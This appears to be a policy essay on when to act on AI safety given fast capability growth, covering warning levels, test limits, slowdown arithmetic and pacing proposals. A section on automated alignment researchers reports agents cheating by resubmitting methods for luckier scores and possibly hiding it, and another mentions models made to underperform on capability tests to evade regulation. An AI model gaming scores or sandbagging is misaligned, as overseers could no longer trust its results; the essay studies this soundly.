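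Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If a law's compute threshold is set at the amount needed for a dangerous capability when drafting starts, it will be about nine times too high after two years and 27 times too high after three. A developer could then build a model with that capability without being covered by the law.

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold threefold each year to match the fall in compute needed for the dangerous capability, but the threshold would then cover more and more small developers. Setting it relative to the largest training run, say at a tenth of that run's compute, would keep the number of covered developers fairly steady. But that threshold would rise four- to fivefold a year while the compute needed for the capability fell threefold, so the ratio between them would grow 12- to 15-fold a year.

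A capability test avoids this drift but costs more and is easier to dispute. Amodei's proposal uses compute to decide which models need testing and test results to decide which may be released. An efficient model below the compute threshold would still go untested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet legal duties, also depends on compute thresholds set in law, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not.

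### When the tests run out first

A warning level is useless if the tests can't measure it. METR's tasks of early 2026 could reliably measure up to 16 hours, and only the lowest of the three exponential warning levels in the first table is below that limit. Slower growth makes this problem worse because it puts the warning level closer to the threshold, and so further above what the tests can measure.

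In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

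A simple remedy would be to treat the point where tests can no longer rule out danger as the warning. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August. The drawback is having to act early. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, so the warning would come between 300 and 665 days before the threshold. If the response takes a year, that could be ten months too soon or two months too late.

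The other remedy is to build longer tests. Timing three people on each of 20 one-month tasks would take five person-years of skilled work before any model attempted them. A planner who expects to need such tests should order them while the current tests still work.

### Jumps past the warning level

The formula for W assumes smooth growth, but capability increases in steps, with each new model. If the warning level is 1/3.6 of the threshold, one model can be below the warning level and the next, with a fourfold improvement, above the threshold. The improvement would have to be more than 17-fold for this to happen with a warning level at 1/17 of the threshold.

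The planner can leave room for jumps by replacing the growth expected between tests with J, the largest plausible improvement from one model to the next:

W = H* / (J · 2^(L′/D))

Here L′ is the response time without the testing interval, which is 275 days in the earlier example. METR's estimate rose 2.45-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Using 2.45 for J and a doubling time of 130.8 days lowers the warning level from 24 hours to 16. The drawback of this extra protection is that, on the trend, the warning would come about 80 days earlier. A jump larger than any in the record could still make the warning come too late.

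Testing partly trained models makes the jumps smaller. OpenAI provides for such tests when it forecasts that a model could pose severe risks during development. The tests use computing power and staff time, and may delay the training run. They also miss gains that come after training, when someone finds a better way to use a model. In OpenAI's hypothetical cybersecurity scenario, the forecast of Critical risk resulted from the discovery of a new prompting technique. The company therefore treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so an old model may need retesting.

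### The cost of false alarms

Each of these remedies lowers the warning level, which makes false alarms more likely. After a false alarm, the planner may spend money on safeguards years before anyone needs them, and staff may take the next warning less seriously.

A standard result from inventory planning helps to set the balance. If each day of being ready too early costs E and each day of being late costs F, the total expected cost is lowest when the chance of being late is

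E/(E + F)

If a day's lateness is nine times as bad as a day of unneeded readiness, the planner should accept a 10% chance of being late. If the errors in the measurements and the threshold together have a standard deviation of one doubling, as in the earlier forecast, the warning level should then be 1.28 doublings lower than the formula for W gives, or 10 hours instead of 24. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, this moves the average warning 168 days earlier. F is hard to estimate for a catastrophe, and a planner who makes it large enough can justify acting at almost any level.

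Two warning levels can reduce the expense. At 10 hours, the company might test more often, design the safeguard and agree on who will decide. At 24 hours, it would start building the safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI already uses High capability in AI self-improvement as an early milestone for the larger investments it will need at the Critical level.

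The low-cost first stage works only if the company can finish building its safeguards between the second warning level and the threshold. Using two stages also requires more tests and decisions, and the company may get used to passing the first level without consequences. But it delays the largest running costs until there is better evidence. OpenAI says that running its new monitoring system takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

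## Dividing effort between early and later action

Planners rarely have enough people and money to start every safeguard at once. Some work has to begin long before any warning, while other work benefits from waiting until people know more about the danger. Fast growth leaves less time for both, but that does not mean everything should start now.

### Ord's five factors

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives one reason to delay work and four reasons to do it early.

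The reason to delay is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats less clearly than close ones, so early work may address the wrong danger, or one that other researchers would have dealt with anyway. For example, someone who spent 2014 designing safeguards for game-playing programs might have found that few of those safeguards suited later language models.

Course setting is best done early, because a mistake in direction wastes more work the longer it lasts. If a company is testing its models for the wrong dangers, finding out this year avoids several years of useless tests. Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill, organisation or influence. A government that trains a team to test AI models can use the team's skill on every later model. Growth is work that brings in more workers or money, such as a university course that trains students to become safety researchers.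 Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later.

Serial depth matters when work has stages that must happen in order. A company protecting its models against theft has to design a security system, build it, let outsiders attack it and then repair the weaknesses. Hiring ten times as many engineers won't make this ten times as fast. Ord was least sure of this factor, since the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

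He thought that direct research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He advised spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more direct research afterwards.

That advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. With less time, most of these factors weaken. A field that grows by 20% a year is 95 times as large after 25 years but only 1.4 times as large after two, so recruiting has little time to enlarge it. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because a planner two years from a danger threshold can study models that resemble the dangerous one. Serial depth does not weaken, because a safeguard that needs four six-month stages takes two years whether the threshold is two years away or twenty. When time is short, planners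 should therefore do more direct work and start with the safeguards that need the longest sequence of stages.

### The value of work for an early deadline

Planners don't know how much time they have, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, shows how this uncertainty affects the value of work. He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand. Each tenfold increase in work then adds about the same chance of solving it, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work x done by the deadline:

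chance of success = constant + k · ln x

One more unit of work adds k/x to that chance. If the scenario has probability p, the unit is worth p · k/x. The constant k cancels when a planner compares two scenarios, which leaves

value of a unit of work ∝ p/x

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the danger threshold comes early, after 1,000 researcher-years of work, and a 75% chance that it comes late, after 10,000. Each researcher-year aimed at the early scenario is worth 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025, compared with 0.75/10,000, or 0.000075, for the late scenario. Work on the early scenario is therefore 3.3 times as valuable per researcher-year, even though that scenario is a third as likely.

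Cotton-Barratt reached the same ratio with estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. According to the median estimates, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely and would receive a tenth as much total work, but relevant work on it was 1.5 times as easy. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and 1.5 gives 3.3. The individual estimates varied so much that combining the lowest gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives about 150.

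Faster AI progress changes the inputs in two ways. First, it shortens the time to both deadlines. If that time halves and researchers do the same amount of work each year, the totals fall to 500 and 5,000 researcher-years. Each unit of work is then worth twice as much in both scenarios, so the ratio between them stays at 3.3. Second, faster progress makes the early scenario more likely. If that scenario's probability rises from 25% to 50%, the ratio rises to 10.

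Late work becomes more valuable than early work if the early scenario is unlikely enough. With a tenfold difference in total work, this happens when the probability of the early scenario falls below 1 in 11, or about 9%. At a probability of 25%, late work is more valuable if its total is less than 3,000 researcher-years.

Cotton-Barratt warns that a different assumption about returns can also remove the advantage of early work. If the chance of success rose with the square root of the work, the ratio in the example would be 1.05. If every unit of work added the same chance of success, late work would be three times as valuable as early work.

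His second model allows for work attracting more work. If effort on a problem grows exponentially by itself, 1% more work today still means 1% more at the deadline, whenever that comes. The value of a unit of work then depends on the scenario's probability and on how much work people have already done. Under this model, the median estimates made late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work. Cotton-Barratt thinks reality falls somewhere between the two models and that both scenarios deserve attention. He also suspects that people neglect early scenarios because work on them will probably look foolish if AI comes late.

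Neither model fits a safeguard that is useless until it is complete. If a secure data centre takes three years to build and the early deadline is two years away, money spent on it does nothing for the early scenario, however high its p/x. The formula suits open research questions, where any extra work might produce the answer, but for construction, planners should use the response time.

### Acting a week earlier against COVID-19

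The best-known evidence that acting early helps when growth is exponential comes from epidemics. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, fitted a transmission model to data on US cases, deaths and travel between counties. They simulated the same control measures starting one or two weeks earlier. In the preprint, starting one week earlier would have avoided 54% of the deaths reported by 3 May 2020 (95% range 44 to 64%), and starting two weeks earlier would have avoided 89%.

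Estimates for England's first COVID-19 wave show that locking down a week later would have added more deaths than locking down a week earlier would have prevented. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* puts deaths in that wave at about 48,600, and estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced them to 25,600 and one week later would have raised them to 132,800. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* calculates that locking down a week earlier could also have shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35.

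When the growth rate is constant, delaying the whole response to an epidemic by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths, as *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* explains for Spain.

Acting earlier is not always better, even in an epidemic. The English study of deaths notes that an earlier lockdown could lead to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* cites research in which planners do best by delaying a measure while they learn about the disease, but adds that an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19 in early 2020 leaves effectively no time to learn. AI planners have months between doublings, which is enough time to run several rounds of tests.

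More importantly, the comparison with AI fails because a doubling of the time horizon does not necessarily double the harm. In an epidemic, each infection does harm and causes further infections, so delaying action by one doubling doubles the damage. If an AI danger appears only at a threshold, a safeguard finished a year before that point prevents no more harm than one finished the day before, though finishing early protects against the danger arriving sooner than forecast.

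Lockdowns also slowed the epidemic itself, whereas better protection against theft doesn't slow the growth of AI capability. And health authorities knew that reducing contact would reduce infections, while AI planners often don't know which safeguard will work. The comparison is closer for measures that slow AI development and for harms that spread by copying, such as an AI system that copies itself from one computer to another.

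### How much time a slowdown gains

Call the time left at the current growth rate R, and suppose that a government or a group of companies permanently cuts that rate by a fraction c. On a straight line, the slope falls from b to b(1 − c). On an exponential, the doubling time rises from D to D/(1 − c). Either way the remaining time becomes R/(1 − c), so the slowdown adds

R/(1 − c) − R = R · c/(1 − c)

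Cutting the growth rate by 20% lengthens the remaining time by 25%, which adds six months if 24 months remain but one month if four remain. The same holds for hyperbolic growth if the cut applies to k in the growth equation, the effort put into improving the technology, because every step then takes 25% longer.

The table shows how close AI would seem to the danger threshold at each point. The exponential doubles every six months, and the straight line takes six years to rise from zero to the threshold.

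| Months left | Added by a 20% cut | Added by a 50% cut | Level on the exponential | Level on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 months | 24 months | 6% of the threshold | 67% |
| 12 | 3 months | 12 months | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 1 month | 4 months | 63% | 94% |

A given slowdown therefore gains the same amount of time on either curve, but under exponential growth, less seems to have happened while plenty of time is left. With two years to go, a planner facing linear growth can point to a system two-thirds of the way to the threshold, while one facing exponential growth has to argue for a slowdown at one-sixteenth. By the time capability on the exponential reaches 63% of the threshold, gaining six months requires cutting the growth rate by 60%, compared with 20% when two years remained.

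These figures assume that the cut lasts until AI reaches the threshold. A temporary cut that lasts T months gains only c · T months, and a complete pause gains as many months as it lasts, whether it comes early or late. It can therefore make sense to save a short pause for later, when researchers will know more about what they need the time for. The gain will be smaller than c · T if companies stockpile chips and research ideas during the slowdown and then catch up.

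### Better information and badly designed rules

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio first published in full in January 2025, calls the choice between acting and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when AI capability jumps.

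In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades, as electricity did. Even if capability grows quickly, businesses and public services need time to find uses for AI, reorganise their work and meet safety requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty, rather than drastically limiting development.

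Their argument is strongest for jobs and economic growth, which depend on wide adoption. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a few attackers can do great damage with a model that most businesses haven't started to use. A planner could reasonably expect the same model to affect employment gradually and network security suddenly.

Premature rules can also miss their target. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, built on a model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the law's threshold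 would still have quickly become outdated.

Anton Leicht's 2025 essay *A Moving Target* describes how European Union lawmakers had the same difficulty. They first wrote the AI Act for AI systems with particular uses, then added rules for general-purpose models based on training compute. Developers then began to get large gains from using more compute after training, so regulators had to adjust the rules again. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive AI regulation, although he opposes a ban on state AI laws and supports simpler steps such as transparency.

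He also doubts rules that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of capability. A vague condition leaves companies unsure when it applies, while a precise test lets developers train for it or make a model underperform to avoid regulation. Politicians also gain little credit for passing a law that may have no effect for years. These are serious problems for such rules, and good reasons for independent testers to use several tests and keep some private.

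Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. Governments would protect whistleblowers, test models, hire far more experts, improve security at AI companies and require companies to report on their models. A US reporting rule proposed under President Biden, for example, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years, so governments can't wait until the danger is obvious to start.

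Building this capacity also has risks, because a government with more power to regulate may use it too soon or against political enemies. Because of the danger of abuse, Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their plan and want elected politicians to oversee the agencies. They also accept that preparation will not be enough if very powerful AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. The hardest part is deciding when that point has come. A warning level chosen in advance would help, because a government that waits until everyone agrees may have less than one doubling time left to act.

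Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a three-year "learning period" without certain kinds of state AI law, which is closer to waiting. It would also require developers to publish information about safety and the intended behaviour of their models. In three years, time horizons would grow 48-fold even at the slowest of METR's fitted rates. Unlike a warning level, a fixed period therefore depends on slow growth. Ending it early would also be difficult because Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock).

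### AI systems that do safety research

Waiting would be more attractive if AI systems could do the safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery of users and invented facts. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. They could see one another's results, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

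The best methods reduced all ten problems on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. For each of these, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

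The comparison favoured the agents because they could improve their methods after seeing the results, while the humans submitted each idea only once. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that AI can find many promising methods, which people can then refine.

A second experiment resembled the task developers will face with future models. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

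All of this work depended on tests that reveal the failure, so the agents can't fix a danger that nobody has learned to measure. Some dangers may appear only when AI systems work for days, and testing for those takes far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. More capable agents might hide their cheating better.

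How much a planner can leave to AI depends on when such agents become useful. If they become useful two doublings before the danger threshold, and the doubling time is 130.8 days, researchers have 8.6 months to use them. In that time, researchers can do about seven years of work if the agents make research ten times as fast, but only 13 months of work if slow experiments and human checks limit the speedup to 1.5 times. The same agents may also speed up capability research, which would shorten the 8.6 months.

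Relying on automated research therefore still requires early work to build the tests, find ways to catch cheating, and decide which results humans must check. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the prospect of cheap AI labour is even a reason to concentrate on early deadlines. If AI agents raised the total work in the late scenario from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years, a unit of human work on the early scenario would be 33 times as valuable as one on the late scenario.

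### Three plans and three curves

A planner who is unsure of the growth curve can compare plans by their regret, which is a plan's loss under a given curve minus the loss of the best plan under that curve. The table shows invented losses, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Linear or slowing | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 40 (0) | 30 |
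| Prepare, then act at a warning level | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 60 (20) | 20 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (40) | 100 (60) | 60 |

Acting now costs 30, partly because some rules will fit the technology badly, and it still allows 10 of damage under the fastest growth. Preparing costs 10, and taking better-informed measures at the warning level costs another 10. Under the fastest growth, those measures come too late to prevent 40 of damage. Waiting costs nothing if growth is slow, but a great deal otherwise.

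Preparing has the smallest worst-case regret, at 20. If the damage that the fastest growth causes before the safeguards are ready rises from 40 to more than 50, the largest regret of preparing exceeds 30, and acting now becomes the better plan. This is most likely when the response time is much longer than the warning time. Acting now also becomes better if its cost falls from 30 to below 25, for instance because lawmakers find simpler rules that remain useful over time.

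Regret doesn't account for how likely each curve is. With the mixed weights from the earlier forecast (10% for the line, 75% for the exponentials and 15% for shortening doubling times), the expected loss is 25 for preparing, 31.5 for acting now and 60 for waiting. If the weight on the line stays at 10%, acting now becomes the better plan when the chance of the fastest growth exceeds about 37%.

A planner can also decide separately for each measure whether to start now or wait for a warning. Better security for AI models takes a long time to build and is useful under every growth curve, so it makes sense to start now. Detailed rules for a particular training method may be obsolete within a year and can wait. This avoids many of the drawbacks of acting now while giving an early start to safeguards that would otherwise be late.

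### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. The proposed effort belongs with preparation in the table because it would create the ability to slow down without specifying when to use it.

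Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, go further and suggest rules for when American companies may develop AI above a given level of capability. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze. Neither country would train or release new models until both could ensure that AI would remain under human control, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Both proposals would restrict development directly, so they are ways of acting now, though a treaty with China could take a long time to agree.

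Amodei has since proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic. If such a limit prevented faster-than-exponential growth, the column for that case could be removed, and the largest regret of preparing would fall from 20 to 10. But lawmakers would have to pass the limit before growth accelerates, so they couldn't wait for a late warning.

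Smaller companies object that a slowdown would protect the current leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model at the time of a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar criticism of slowdowns arranged privately between companies. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. A law that applied to everyone would avoid the problem of a private agreement, but it could still preserve the leaders' advantage.

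The other main objection is that China would overtake the United States. President Trump wrote that only China was happy about fears of AI going rogue. But China does not seem to welcome the idea either. It called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. How much this matters depends on how far behind the followers are and how much they rely on the leaders. Bellamy estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones. If the leaders are 24 months from a danger threshold and a rival is six months behind them, the leaders slowing their progress by 20% alone would delay their arrival to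 month 30, when the rival also arrives. Slowing further would gain no more time, because the rival would reach the threshold first.

If the rival's growth also falls by 20%, it arrives after 37.5 months. The leaders could then cut their own growth by up to 36% before the rival overtook them, and the world would gain 13.5 months instead of six.
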